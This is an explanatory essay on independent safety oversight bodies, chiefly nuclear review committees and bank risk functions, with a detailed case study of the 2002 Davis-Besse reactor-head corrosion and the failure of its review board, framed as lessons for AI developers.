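# Independent safety oversight boards in nuclear, pharmaceutical and financial firms, and what AI developers could take from them

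## What an independent oversight body is and how to judge one

An independent oversight body is a committee, board or outside firm that reviews a company's safety or risk decisions without taking part in making them. Several industries whose failures can kill people or ruin them financially have such bodies. Nuclear utilities use committees of senior experts from outside the plant. Companies and institutions that run clinical trials show the results so far to a panel of outsiders, who advise whether the trial should continue. Drug companies that settle misconduct cases with the US government often have to hire an outside reviewer, and large banks have a risk committee on the board of directors. All of these bodies are separate from line management, the managers directly responsible for running the plant, trial or business under review.

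These precedents now come up in discussions of advanced AI because a developer, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, can be both the creator and the primary assessor of its own technology. Medium-sized research labs also usually had no internal audit team, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Six AI companies have since promised board oversight of their safety controls in a voluntary accord with President Trump, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, September 2026).

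### Why managers are poor judges of their own safety decisions

A driver with a ferry to catch notices that a front tyre is nearly bald. Changing it means missing the boat, and the tyre has held for months. If it bursts on the motorway, the people in the next lane will be in the crash too, though they never agreed to the risk. A mechanic looking at the same tyre has no ferry to catch and hasn't spent months getting used to it.

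Managers are under pressure to put production ahead of safety. Companies mostly pay and promote them for output, so a safety measure that delays output hurts them now, while the accident it prevents might never have happened anyway. Isabella Arndorfer of the Bank for International Settlements and Andrea Minto of Utrecht University write in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015) that bank management had tied pay more to financial targets than to control of risk. They also ask, without answering, how a bank should pay a trader who meets every control objective but brings in no revenue.

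Familiarity is a less noticeable problem. A manager who has lived with a defect for a long time tends to treat each uneventful day as evidence that the defect is harmless, but this is weak evidence when accidents are rare. If a fault causes an accident on one day in a thousand, there is still about a 90% chance that a hundred days will pass without one. Selting (2018), in *Independent Oversight*, a guideline of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, warns of "home blindness" among reviewers who stay too long in one place, and advises against recruiting a plant's reviewers from its own staff where there is a choice. If long exposure to a plant can stop reviewers from noticing its defects, it can presumably do the same to the people who run it.

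Harm to outsiders remains a problem even when managers see the risk clearly, because a company that counts only its own losses will accept more risk than the public would. *Changing banking for good* (Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013), the report of a UK inquiry into the conduct of banks, described many bankers as having taken part in a "one-way bet" in which they won either a great deal or slightly less, while taxpayers and others covered the losses. The cash cost of the British bail-outs peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country. Better advice to the company does not solve this problem. Someone has to represent the people outside the company, or have the power to make it take them into account.

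The board of directors is poorly placed to do all this because, although it oversees management, it sees little at first hand. The Institute of Internal Auditors points out in *The Three Lines Model* that directors commonly meet a few times a year while doing other jobs, and that without an independent source they hear from managers who may report "only what makes them look good". Something like this happened at the Swiss bank UBS before the 2008 crisis. Arndorfer and Minto recount that news of its growing positions in US mortgage securities did not reach the top layers of management and was watered down in general reports.

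### Where an oversight body sits

Companies often describe their internal checks with the three lines model. Operating staff control risk as they work, a separate risk and compliance function checks them, and internal auditors check both. The idea is more than twenty years old. The IIA (2020) dropped "of defense" from the name when it issued the current version, which it updated in 2024. The board, outside auditors and the state are not part of the three lines but surround them.

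| Who | What they do about risk | Whom they mainly answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Line management and operating staff (first line) | Run the operation and control its risks day by day | Chief executive |
| Risk and compliance staff (second line) | Set limits, monitor, advise and challenge | Senior management, sometimes also the board |
| Internal audit (third line) | Tests periodically whether the controls work | Board, usually through its audit committee |
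| Board of directors | Decides how much risk the company accepts and oversees the rest | Shareholders and other stakeholders |
| Outside auditors | Give a further opinion, at the board's request or because the law demands one | Board, and the users of their reports |
| State regulator | Sets rules, inspects and penalises | Government and public |

The important boundary in the table is between risk staff and internal audit. Risk staff write policies and set limits, so they share in management's decisions, and the IIA holds that they are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. A chief risk officer who reports directly to the board has some distance from the business but is still a manager. Internal audit makes no such decisions. The IIA reasons that people cannot give an independent opinion of something they are responsible for.

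Oversight bodies don't fit into a single row of this scheme. A bank's risk committee is part of the board, the experts on a nuclear review committee advise senior executives, and a reviewer under a government settlement is an outside firm. Selting's division fits them better. He lists four layers at a nuclear plant: checks within the line organisation, oversight by senior managers, independent oversight, and external oversight by regulators and international bodies. Having several layers is meant to prevent a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats every safeguard at once. Layers therefore add protection only to the extent that they can fail for different reasons. Four reviews of the same management report offer less protection than their number suggests, because an error in the report could mislead all four.

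The model's record in banking is a warning against reading much into an organisation chart. The Parliamentary Commission concluded that the three lines had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security", with blurred responsibilities, and with risk, compliance and audit officers who lacked the status to challenge front-line staff. Arndorfer and Minto trace the failures to four weaknesses:

- the business units' incentive to earn revenue;
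- control staff who drift towards the views of the risk-takers they work beside;
- thinner skills and lower pay in the control functions;
- audit plans that rest on a poor assessment of where the risks are.

Both examples are instructive because someone at the bank had noticed a problem. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year. The back office and risk control made repeated inquiries, but he gave false answers and nobody pressed him hard enough. At UBS, internal auditors found weaknesses in the controls on the critical mortgage desk but took months to finalise their report.

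*Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, still lists siloed knowledge, disputed accountabilities and excessive duplication among the difficulties of the three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) recommends the model to AI companies but acknowledges that poor implementation is a common obstacle.

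### Advisory and binding power

An oversight body with advisory power gives its opinion but does not make the decision. Nuclear committees of the kind Selting describes make recommendations to the chief executive or the chief nuclear officer. Advice can still have force if ignoring it is uncomfortable, and Selting's guideline includes a procedure for putting pressure on managers who do. When a line manager makes no progress on a known issue, the reviewers send a formal letter asking for a plan of action, which is called elevation. If that fails, they write to someone more senior, which is called escalation. Each letter makes it harder for a manager to plead ignorance later. But recipients don't have to agree with the letters, and Selting acknowledges that the procedure depends on senior leaders taking it seriously.

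Approval and veto are both binding powers, but if the body does nothing, a decision that needs its approval is stopped, while one subject only to its veto goes ahead. A body with a veto therefore depends on hearing about the decision in time, and line management usually controls the schedule. A body with the power of approval can wait until it has the information it wants, though it will come under pressure for delaying the decision.

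A body may also report to a regulator. This gives it no authority of its own over the company, but it informs someone who has authority, and managers who know that a report will go out may act before it does. One drawback is that employees may talk less freely to a reviewer who passes on what they say.

More power can make an oversight body less independent. According to the IIA, internal auditors protect their independence by making no management decisions and by declining to vouch for activities they recently ran. A committee that approves a restart has a stake in it, which makes the committee an awkward choice to investigate that restart later. A partial remedy is for the body to judge only what management proposes and leave repairs to management. Selting recommends this for nuclear reviewers, who identify problems and check that they have been fixed but are not responsible for devising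 the fixes. Some of the conflict surely remains wherever the body's approval is required.

### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean several things, and a body may be independent in one respect and captive in another.

**Appointment.** Whoever can appoint and remove the members can influence what they say. For internal audit, the IIA says the board, not the chief executive, should hire and fire the head of audit. This protects the auditor from managers, but not from a board that does not want to hear bad news.

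Most oversight bodies have some conflict of interest over pay, because the company under review usually bears the cost. The Parliamentary Commission noted the widely held view that credit rating agencies have a fundamental conflict of this kind, because in most cases the firms that issue financial products pay for the ratings. Payment arrangements can differ in who sets the fee, whether it depends on the company's results, and whether the company can stop paying after an unwelcome finding.

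**Information.** A body that reads only what management sends it will tend to reach management's conclusions, even if its members are honest. The IIA asks for "unfettered access to people, resources, and data", and Selting wants reviewers to collect facts themselves by walking the plant, sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff. Figures on fraud suggest that being close to the organisation also helps. The IIA cites a 2020 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which tips uncovered 40 percent of reported cases and internal audit 15 percent. Outside auditors, who were more detached, had examined the accounts of 83 percent of the victim organisations but found only 4 percent of the frauds. The IIA represents internal auditors, so it has an interest in that comparison, and fraud is not the same as a safety problem.

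**Career.** Reviewers also have to think about their next job. Selting says they should be able to raise difficult observations without fear of reprisal. He also suggests rotating experienced staff out of line management into oversight for two to four years and then back, which brings in current knowledge and makes the reviewers more credible. But a reviewer who will soon return to line management has reason to go easy on a future boss. Outsiders near the end of their careers have less reason to do so, but they may know the plant less well.

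These kinds of independence can conflict. The people with the best information are mostly insiders, whose pay and career prospects depend on the company, so every design requires a compromise.

### Six questions for comparing oversight bodies

The same six questions can be put to a nuclear committee, a trial panel or a committee of bank directors.

1. **Who created it?** A company that sets up a body of its own accord can usually dissolve it or rewrite its remit. That is harder when the body exists because of a law, a licence condition or a settlement.
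2. **Who sits on it?** This covers expertise and time as well as appointment, pay and career. Selting's list of what reviewers need runs from nuclear engineering to courage.
3. **What does it see?** The answer includes whether the body can go looking for itself, and whether it sees things early enough to matter.
4. **What can it do?** It may advise, approve, veto, report to a regulator, or have some combination of these powers.
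5. **Who enforces its findings?** A body may have the right to say no and nobody to make the refusal stick. Enforcement can come from the board, a regulator or a court, and in some arrangements it comes from no one.
6. **How did it perform when tested?** A real test is an occasion when there was a problem to find, or when management wanted to go ahead and the body had grounds to object.

The last question is the hardest to answer fairly. A weak oversight body can go years without an accident, so a quiet record proves little. The public record also overrepresents failures, because a body that fails may leave behind an accident and an official inquiry, while one that talks a manager out of a bad decision may leave only the minutes of a meeting. Known cases are therefore better evidence of how these bodies fail than of how often they fail.

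## Off-site safety review committees at nuclear utilities

An off-site review committee is a group of senior experts from outside a nuclear plant's management who review the plant's safety for the utility. Many American utilities call theirs a nuclear safety review board. Its members direct audits, read reports on plant changes, faults and rule violations, and give their opinion to a senior executive of the company. A plant usually also has an on-site committee of its own staff, which reviews proposals first. The off-site committee adds a second review by people who aren't responsible for keeping the reactor running, but it can only advise and cannot shut the plant down.

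### How the committee got into the operating licence

The American requirement began as a voluntary standard. In 1969 the American Nuclear Society, a professional association, started writing a standard for how utilities should run their plants. The government did not yet formally require quality assurance during operation, meaning checks that keep a plant as sound as its designers intended. The standard came out in 1972 as ANSI N18.7. The federal regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), endorsed it in what became Regulatory Guide 1.33, and later endorsed the 1976 edition.

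The American Nuclear Society revised the standard after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and three more times by 2006. The NRC did not update its guide to endorse any of these revisions, so utilities kept using the 1976 edition, according to the foreword to the Society's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012).

Only laws, regulations, licences and orders contain binding requirements, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (May 2026), so a standard or regulatory guide does not bind a utility by itself. The committee therefore became compulsory when its duties were written into a plant's technical specifications, which are an appendix to the operating licence. The same appendix contains the reactor's safety limits. If a plant exceeds one, the operators must shut down the reactor and cannot restart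 it without formal NRC permission (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*).

Because the committee was written into the licence, the NRC had a say in its make-up. *Resubmits Tech Spec pages re administration of plant review board* (2020), a filing in the NRC's public library, records that one utility rewrote the licence pages on its two review boards after an NRC request in September 1986. The new pages required two of the people concerned to be at least department managers. Including the committee in the licence also made trivial changes laborious. *Forwards License Amend Request 91-07 to Licenses DPR-80 & DPR-82* (2017), in the same library, describes how another utility had to request a licence amendment because its off-site committee had a new name, "nuclear safety oversight committee".

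### What one board had to review

The licence for Millstone Unit 3, a reactor in Connecticut, gave its nuclear review board a long list of duties. In the version that the NRC (1994) had on file, the board had to review:

- safety evaluations of changes to equipment, systems and procedures, and of tests and experiments, that the plant had carried out on its own authority;
- proposed changes, tests and experiments that raised an "unreviewed safety question", which the plant could not settle alone;
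- proposed changes to the technical specifications or the licence;
- violations of regulations, licence requirements or internal procedures that mattered for nuclear safety;
- significant abnormalities in operation, signs of unexpected deficiencies in design, and every event that the plant had to report to the regulator;
- the reports and minutes of the on-site committee.

The board also directed audits. At least once a year, auditors had to check the plant's compliance with its licence and the performance, training and qualifications of its staff. At least every six months, they had to check the results of efforts to correct deficiencies that affected nuclear safety. The shorter interval makes sense because people get used to a known defect that nobody has properly fixed. The board or the executive vice president for nuclear operations could add any other subject they thought appropriate.

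Plant staff write nearly all the documents on the review list, so the board learns of a violation from them only if someone at the plant has recognised it and written it down. Audits are the main protection against this, because the board can send people to examine something that no report has mentioned. How much protection they give depends on whether the board uses its freedom to choose audit subjects or works through the fixed list.

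### One plant change, step by step

Suppose that engineers at Millstone in 1994 want to replace a valve in a cooling system with a different type.

1. The engineers write a safety evaluation, which has to settle whether the new valve raises an unreviewed safety question. One test, as NRC staff described it, was whether a change increased the probability or the consequences of an accident that the plant's safety analysis already covered.
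2. The on-site committee considers the proposal. Its members know the cooling system well, but they work at the plant and may have been waiting for the valve.
3. If the answer is no, the plant can install the valve without asking the NRC. The off-site board receives the evaluation and verifies that the change "did not constitute" an unreviewed safety question. As the past tense suggests, the valve may already be in service by then.
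4. If the answer is yes, the board has to review the proposal itself, and the plant needs the NRC's approval before going ahead.
5. Later the board reads the on-site committee's minutes. If the valve turns out to be faulty and staff repair it, the six-monthly audit should cover the repair.

The plant's answer at the first step determines whether the off-site board sees a change before or after it is made. If the engineers wrongly answer no, the valve may already be working in a running reactor when an outsider first notices the mistake, and following the outsider's advice could then require an outage. Managers will find that advice much harder to accept than a comment on a drawing. Still, the arrangement is reasonable because a plant makes many small changes, and a part-time committee that had to clear each one beforehand would either delay the plant's work or approve most of them with little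 scrutiny.

Suppose the board decides the valve is unsafe. It can tell the company's executives so in strong terms and ask for an audit, but it cannot order anyone to remove the valve or stop the reactor. Under a 1985 licence page for Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose board later failed to catch a serious problem, the board "shall report to and advise" a company executive (NRC (1985) has the marked-up text). If the executive disagrees, the reactor keeps running unless it breaches a licence limit or the NRC steps in.

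### The move into quality assurance programmes

According to the American Nuclear Society, many utilities obtained changes to their licences and quality assurance programmes over the years so that they could follow Regulatory Guide 1.33 in other ways. A quality assurance programme is the company's own manual of checks. The committee's duties are easier to change in the programme than in the licence, but the utility still needs the NRC's prior approval for any "reduction in commitment".

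Utilities and the regulator argued about what that phrase covered. In the 1990s the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to loosen the rule, complaining that the NRC sometimes demanded approval for any change, however little it mattered for safety. The Federal Register (1999) reprinted NEI's examples, which included changes to a company's organisation and to who approves administrative procedures.

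Some opponents of the petition saw it as part of a wider tendency in the industry to cut safety jobs to save money. NRC staff agreed in principle that utilities should be able to make more changes without NRC approval, but rejected NEI's proposed test for which ones, the same test that plants used for valves and pumps. The NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999) then proposed to exempt routine and administrative changes that should not make a programme less effective. That would presumably cover renaming a committee, but abolishing one would be hard to describe as routine.

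### EB 16-23: the proposal to drop the licence requirement

In 2016 NEI went further. Its efficiency bulletin EB 16-23, *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*, set out a three-phase plan. Utilities would first remove the formal licensing requirement for the committee. In the two later phases they would scale it down to what they needed to meet CO.4, "Corporate Independent Oversight", an objective of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own peer-review body.

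NEI argued that utilities could then plan and target the committee's work better. A fixed list of reviews takes up senior people's time even when the plant's problems lie elsewhere. Reviews at a nuclear plant also overlap a lot, since auditors, internal assessors, INPO reviewers and government inspectors may all look at the same departments. Selting warns of "assessment fatigue" and advises reviewers to coordinate their plans. NEI's companion bulletin, *Optimized Corporate Oversight and Assessment*, described how to remove redundant oversight at head office while keeping some outside perspective at each level.

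The objection is that the plan replaces a legal duty with an expectation that the industry sets for itself. The NRC can enforce a licence, but a utility that falls short of an INPO objective does not, by doing so, violate any law, regulation, licence or order. The order of the phases makes this worse, because the utility decides how much of a committee it needs only after the legal requirement has gone, when the regulator has lost its most direct means of objecting.

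An expectation of this kind might also not preserve a committee at all. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart, likewise lists corporate independent oversight among its performance objectives. But Selting writes in his guideline for the association only that such committees "could be arranged" as a complement to other independent oversight, or as part of it. A company could plausibly meet the objective with a few staff assessors and an occasional visitor. If INPO reads its own objective the same way, a utility under financial pressure could end up with no standing group of outsiders.

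Efficiency is a convincing reason to cut the fixed lists of mandatory reviews, but a much less convincing reason to remove the committee requirement from the licence. The NRC could have cut the lists and kept a short requirement that each utility have a committee with outside members and the right to choose its own subjects. Utilities would have saved most of the wasted hours and kept the only layer of internal review that brings in senior people from elsewhere.

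### The board at Palisades

Palisades, a single-reactor plant in Michigan, has a review board today under its new owner, Holtec. In July 2025 the NRC approved Holtec's request to move the plant from decommissioning back to an operating licence. According to Holtec (2025), this was the first such approval for an American plant that had shut down.

Holtec needed a quality assurance manual for the restart of the Palisades plant. NRC staff told the company that it was not appropriate to reuse the manual from the previous operator, Entergy, without tailoring it to Holtec and its activities. Holtec submitted its own version as part of an application to transfer operating authority to a new subsidiary. The NRC issued its final documents on that transfer in July 2025, according to its *Palisades Nuclear Plant* page.

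The version of the manual that Holtec gave the NRC in *Supplement to the Response to Requests for Additional Information* (2024) has a chapter on independent safety review and still commits the plant to the February 1978 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.33. The Nuclear Safety Review Board and the vice president who runs the site both report to the chief nuclear officer, so the board's criticism goes to the executive whose organisation it is criticising. The on-site committee reports to the manager in charge of plant operations. A chief nuclear officer has good reason to want early warning of trouble, but is also responsible for reliable operation and may be slow to pass bad news upwards.

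The quality assurance manager has a stronger position on paper than the board of eminent outsiders. The manager works independently of production, reports to a different executive, can stop unsatisfactory work and can take a matter straight to Holtec's president. The board cannot stop work, probably because it makes a different kind of judgement. A quality manager can reject a weld because it fails a written criterion. A board more often concludes something like "maintenance standards are slipping", and it is hard to say exactly which work should stop in response.

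Holtec describes the board as an independent, high-level body that gives senior executives an "unvarnished" assessment, and names three members:

| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Michael Rencheck (chair) | Chief executive of the Canadian nuclear operator Bruce Power from 2016 to 2024, then its executive vice chairman until June 2026; earlier a senior executive at the reactor supplier AREVA |
| Edward Callan | Formerly vice president of the Three Mile Island plant and of nuclear oversight at the utility Exelon; led a subcommittee of the review board for the Tennessee Valley Authority's plants from 2022 to 2025 |
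| Joel Gebbie | Chief nuclear officer of American Electric Power until 2022; now a consultant to the industry and a former chairman of an NEI advisory council |

The three members know how problems at a plant get hidden, and none of them made his career at Holtec, so they would be hard to put off with inadequate answers. But all three come from companies that run or supply reactors, so they may share assumptions that a retired regulator or an academic engineer would question. The industry is also small, and someone who sits on several utilities' boards or consults for them may not want a reputation for being difficult. Nothing in the biographies suggests that any of the three has held back criticism, and a board without operating experience would probably be worse.

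The NRC also has outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In September 2025 the committee reviewed the restart, including both Holtec's actions and the NRC staff's oversight, and gave its conclusions in a public letter to the NRC's chairman (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2025)). The plant's own board reports to Holtec's executives, so outsiders are unlikely to learn whether the executives took its advice.

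### Britain: advice that the company must answer

British nuclear sites have a comparable committee, and the regulator is much more closely involved with it. Condition 13 of the standard site licence requires the licensee (the company that holds the licence) to set up a nuclear safety committee and consult it on specified matters. The condition's text is in the *Technical Inspection Guide* of March 2026, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors.

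The committee needs at least seven members, and five must be present at a meeting, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. ONR approves the terms of reference and can have a member removed by refusing to agree to the appointment. ONR must also receive a full record of each meeting within 14 days. The committee can give advice only in a properly constituted meeting, but the licensee may use a faster procedure, approved by ONR, for urgent safety proposals. ONR warns licensees not to use that procedure for commercial convenience.

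ONR insists that the committee remain purely advisory. Licensees should not ask it to endorse or approve a proposal, although it may advise them to reject one. The reasoning is similar to that for keeping auditors out of management. Like American committees, British ones cannot shut down a reactor.

A British licensee that intends to reject any part of the committee's advice must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR also expects the company to record those reasons in the minutes of the relevant board or management meeting and to share them with the committee's chair, who passes them on to the members. Because the licensee must report its intention to reject the advice, ONR may hear of the disagreement while there is still time to act. Executives may also find the advice harder to dismiss when they have to justify doing so in writing to a regulator with real powers.

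A licensee has to give notice only when it rejects advice, and ONR counts a comment as advice only if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety or break a licence condition. The licensee can reject lesser points without notifying anyone. Those points still appear in the minutes sent to ONR, so the regulator can find them if it reads closely.

Under ONR's test, members aren't independent if they benefit from the licensee in any way beyond their committee fees, which rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Retired staff can serve, but not as the only independent member, and experts from a sister company are acceptable if the overall balance is right. The licence requires only one independent member, so a committee of six insiders and one outsider would meet the minimum. ONR asks for an appropriate balance, and the committee needs the outsider for a quorum, but the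 insiders could still easily outnumber that person in an argument.

British companies also keep internal oversight teams, whose staff inspect the work directly. The Safety Directors' Forum (2025), a group of senior British nuclear executives, recommends in its own voluntary guide, also called *Independent Oversight*, that such a team have authority to "go anywhere, look at anything". It also recommends that the team have a way to raise concerns outside its own management chain, and that the most senior level of the company endorse its mandate. The committee, by contrast, works mostly from papers that the licensee submits on a schedule the licensee draws up. ONR says the committee should have no direct responsibility for checking individual safety submissions, but wants it to take a wider view, including of staffing cuts, outsourcing and safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine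 whether people put safety ahead of competing goals.

A company can follow all these procedures and still have a timid committee. ONR acknowledges that checking that the arrangements comply with the licence will not necessarily show how effective the committee is. Its inspectors may therefore observe a meeting to see whether members challenge presenters.

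## Davis-Besse, 2002: a review board that did not catch the problem

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in northwestern Ohio, found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, calls this the most serious safety issue for the country's commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had a quality assurance department and an off-site review committee, the Company Nuclear Review Board, and the NRC had an inspector based at the plant, but none of them caught the problem.

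### How the hole formed

The cooling water in a reactor of this type contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The steel lid, called the vessel head, has 69 tubes, or nozzles, running through it, most of them for the machinery that moves the control rods. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes, turns to steam and leaves boric acid on the head. Dry crystals do little harm, but acid in solution can corrode carbon steel at around four inches a year, according to tests described by an NRC task force (2002). Such a leak can be too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly.

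Engineers had known about cracked nozzles since 1991, when cracks were found at a French reactor. American reactor owners studied the danger and concluded that if acid attacked a head, routine inspections would reveal it long before the damage became serious. The NRC agreed in 1993. That conclusion depended on inspectors being able to see the head, which was difficult at Davis-Besse. Insulation lay about two inches above the steel, inside an enclosure with small openings near the bottom. FirstEnergy had considered modifying the enclosure to improve access, but put the work off.

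Meanwhile, corrosion products collected on the air cooler fins inside the containment building and on the radiation monitor filters, and came out of the openings in the enclosure. NRC inspectors (2002) later counted all three as missed opportunities, because plant staff had not identified the source. During the spring 2000 refuelling outage, there were red, rusty deposits around the head. Boric acid is white, so the colour should have made people ask where the iron was coming from.

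In 2001 staff at another plant, Oconee, found cracks running around its nozzles. Cracks in that direction are more dangerous because the nozzle could break off. The NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a planned refuelling outage at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but after the company supplied more information, the two sides agreed that the plant would shut down for inspection on 16 February 2002.

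The inspection found cracks right through three nozzles. On 5 March a machine repairing one of them suddenly rotated by 15 degrees. The nozzle had tipped against its neighbour because some of the steel around it was gone. Workers took the nozzle out, dissolved the deposits with hot water and found a cavity five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide. It went all the way through the 6.63-inch steel. Only a stainless steel lining between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick still held back the reactor's cooling water, and it had bulged into the hole. The designers had meant the lining to resist corrosion and had not counted on it to hold pressure.

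If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. If the backup systems had then failed too, the core would probably have melted. FENOC's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), the first root-cause report from FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, cites an analysis in which the head would not have been expected to fail in the condition workers found it in. But the corrosion had been advancing for years without anyone knowing, so the company can't take much credit for shutting the reactor down when it did.

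### What the other layers of checking did

FirstEnergy blamed its own managers first. FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), presented to the regulator that August, traces the failure to a focus on production and a habit of doing only the minimum that regulations required. The company thought its written programmes would have been adequate if staff had followed them.

At the August meeting, Lew Myers, the subsidiary's chief operating officer, described two reports that quality assurance staff had given the managers (NRC 2002, transcript). In about 1999, the staff warned that the plant's investigations into the causes of faults were poor and that many faults kept recurring. "As a senior team we didn't do much with that," Myers said. In 2000, they wrongly reported that workers had cleaned the reactor head thoroughly. Myers thought the person who wrote this had obviously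 never gone down to look at the head.

The plant also once had an independent safety engineering group. Just before the 2000 outage, managers asked the group whether they could delay the work on the enclosure by two more outages. The engineers seem to have been uneasy, because they asked whether the company could do it sooner, but they agreed. John Grobe, the NRC official chairing the meeting, said that even this group had a production focus. A company representative conceded that it did in the one instance he had seen.

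The NRC's failure is in some ways the most troubling because the agency had the power to shut the reactor down. Its senior inspector at the plant learned of the deposits on the head in spring 2000 but did not tell his supervisor or follow up. Staff at his regional office were preoccupied with plants in more obvious trouble. GAO found that the NRC consistently rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" during the years when acid was probably corroding the head, and therefore inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

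GAO also criticised the decision to let the inspection wait until February. NRC staff had no guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down, so they used guidance meant for licence amendments, and they took more than a year to explain their decision. GAO's consultants said the staff's estimate of the accident risk was too low, and even that estimate was above the level the NRC normally accepted.

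### What is known about the review board

FirstEnergy said much less at the August meeting about the Company Nuclear Review Board. Myers said the company had brought in Darrell Eisenhut to assess the board and would probably make some changes. The board met routinely, but managers did not normally involve it at the plant while staff carried out programmes such as the boric acid inspections, because everyone was too busy with the outage. In his answer, Myers did not say who sat on the board, what it had been told or what it had asked.

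Other accounts from the time add little. The NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) includes an evaluation of the board, dated 13 August 2002, among seven company assessments of management and human performance. The summary of the NRC task force's report lists ten kinds of performance problem at the plant, including "ineffective self-assessments of safety performance", but does not mention the board.

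FENOC names one member of the board, John B. Martin. He and an INPO representative assessed the management decisions for the first root-cause report. Martin was an awkward choice because his own board had missed the events he was asked to judge.

### Three explanations for the board's failure

The record is so thin that any explanation of why the board failed is partly guesswork. The simplest is that it didn't know about the problem. People can examine the reactor head during an outage, when the reactor is open, but this was when managers kept the board away. The board would then have had to rely on paperwork, which in 2000 included a mistaken report that the head was clean. But members didn't need to see the reactor to understand the 1999 warning about poor investigations and recurring faults. Boards of this kind normally review how well a plant corrects its deficiencies, so if the warning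 reached the members, they had good reason to press the managers about it.

There is less evidence that the board was too close to management. It did advise a company executive, and managers evidently had a lot of influence over when the board visited the plant. Closeness to management would be a convincing explanation if the board had raised concerns about the deposits and then backed down, as the safety engineers did over the enclosure. But nothing in the accounts from FirstEnergy or the NRC suggests that the board raised any.

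A third possibility is that the board shared the general belief that the deposits were harmless. The NRC task force found that both the industry and the NRC had expected escaping water to leave dry crystals, which would not corrode the head much. According to Nuclear Engineering International, plant staff knew that nozzles would crack eventually but expected to see it happen at other plants first because Davis-Besse was relatively new, but the NRC told the company that its attitude had been closer to "can't happen".

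The NRC's own record makes this the most persuasive of the three. Its inspector knew about the deposits, didn't work for FirstEnergy, and belonged to an agency that could close the plant, yet he did not recognise the danger. A board of experienced nuclear managers might well have reacted in the same way. But operators at other plants had underestimated how fast leaking acid would corrode steel, and those at Davis-Besse had done so at least twice. A reviewer who knew those cases could have challenged the belief by asking whether anyone had seen the steel under the deposits.

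The lack of information and the shared belief that the deposits were harmless probably reinforced each other. Board members who hold that belief have no reason to ask to see the reactor head, and if they stay away during outages they are unlikely to discover their mistake. Myers sensibly suggested bringing some board members in during an outage to assess how staff carried out the programmes. That would give the board more information, but it would do less to correct the shared belief unless one of those members knew enough about corrosion to question it.

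### Restart and penalties

FirstEnergy could not restart the reactor without the NRC's approval. On 13 March 2002 the NRC issued a letter recording six commitments the company had to meet first, such as finding the root cause and checking the rest of the cooling system for similar damage. A special NRC panel later added a checklist that also covered management. Inspectors worked through the management problems in stages. By the end of 2003 they were examining whether the company's fixes had worked and whether its tools for measuring this were adequate (NRC, 2004).

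The company replaced the head with one from a cancelled plant in Michigan and brought in new senior managers. It also set up a restart panel that included outside experts. Myers promised that FirstEnergy would not ask to restart until this panel was comfortable. That promise gave the panel something close to a veto, as long as the company kept it.

The plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the agency's largest fine ever, and the company paid another $28 million under a settlement with the Department of Justice, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The NRC also used a separate order to keep outsiders looking at the plant afterwards.

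### Five years of outside assessments

When the NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, it also changed the plant's licence. FirstEnergy now had to obtain independent assessments every year for five years in four areas:

- operations;
- engineering;
- corrective actions, meaning how the plant finds and fixes its own faults;
- safety culture.

The assessors, like the review board, could not stop the reactor, but the regulator could follow their work, unlike the board's. For the first safety culture assessment, FirstEnergy sent the NRC the plan in August 2004, before the assessors began. They gathered data and interviewed staff for just over two weeks in November and presented their results to plant management in December. The company then sent the NRC their report, with action plans for the areas that needed improvement. Because the NRC had the report, managers who did nothing about a finding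 would have had to explain why to the agency.

Eight months after the restart, outsiders were still finding weaknesses. A staff survey in October 2004 had also found weaknesses in the plant's safety-conscious work environment, meaning whether employees could raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC (2005) sent inspectors back to see whether the company's response to both sets of findings was effective. No one followed up this way in 1999, when quality assurance staff gave an accurate warning and senior managers let it drop.

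Third parties had carried out 20 assessments by the end, which matches one a year in each of four areas for five years. In 2009 the NRC was satisfied that FirstEnergy had dealt with the organisational problems behind the corrosion, and it ended the extra inspections. Its decision is reasonable evidence of improvement, but the NRC had earlier rated the plant a good performer while acid was eating through the reactor head. The assessors' contribution is also hard to judge, because the plant had new managers and closer attention from NRC inspectors over the same period.

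### Inspection procedure 95003

The NRC had to reform itself as well. Its task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In May 2004 GAO reported that the agency had yet to carry out more than half of its planned actions. GAO also recommended that the NRC develop better ways to spot declining safety early, but the NRC disagreed.

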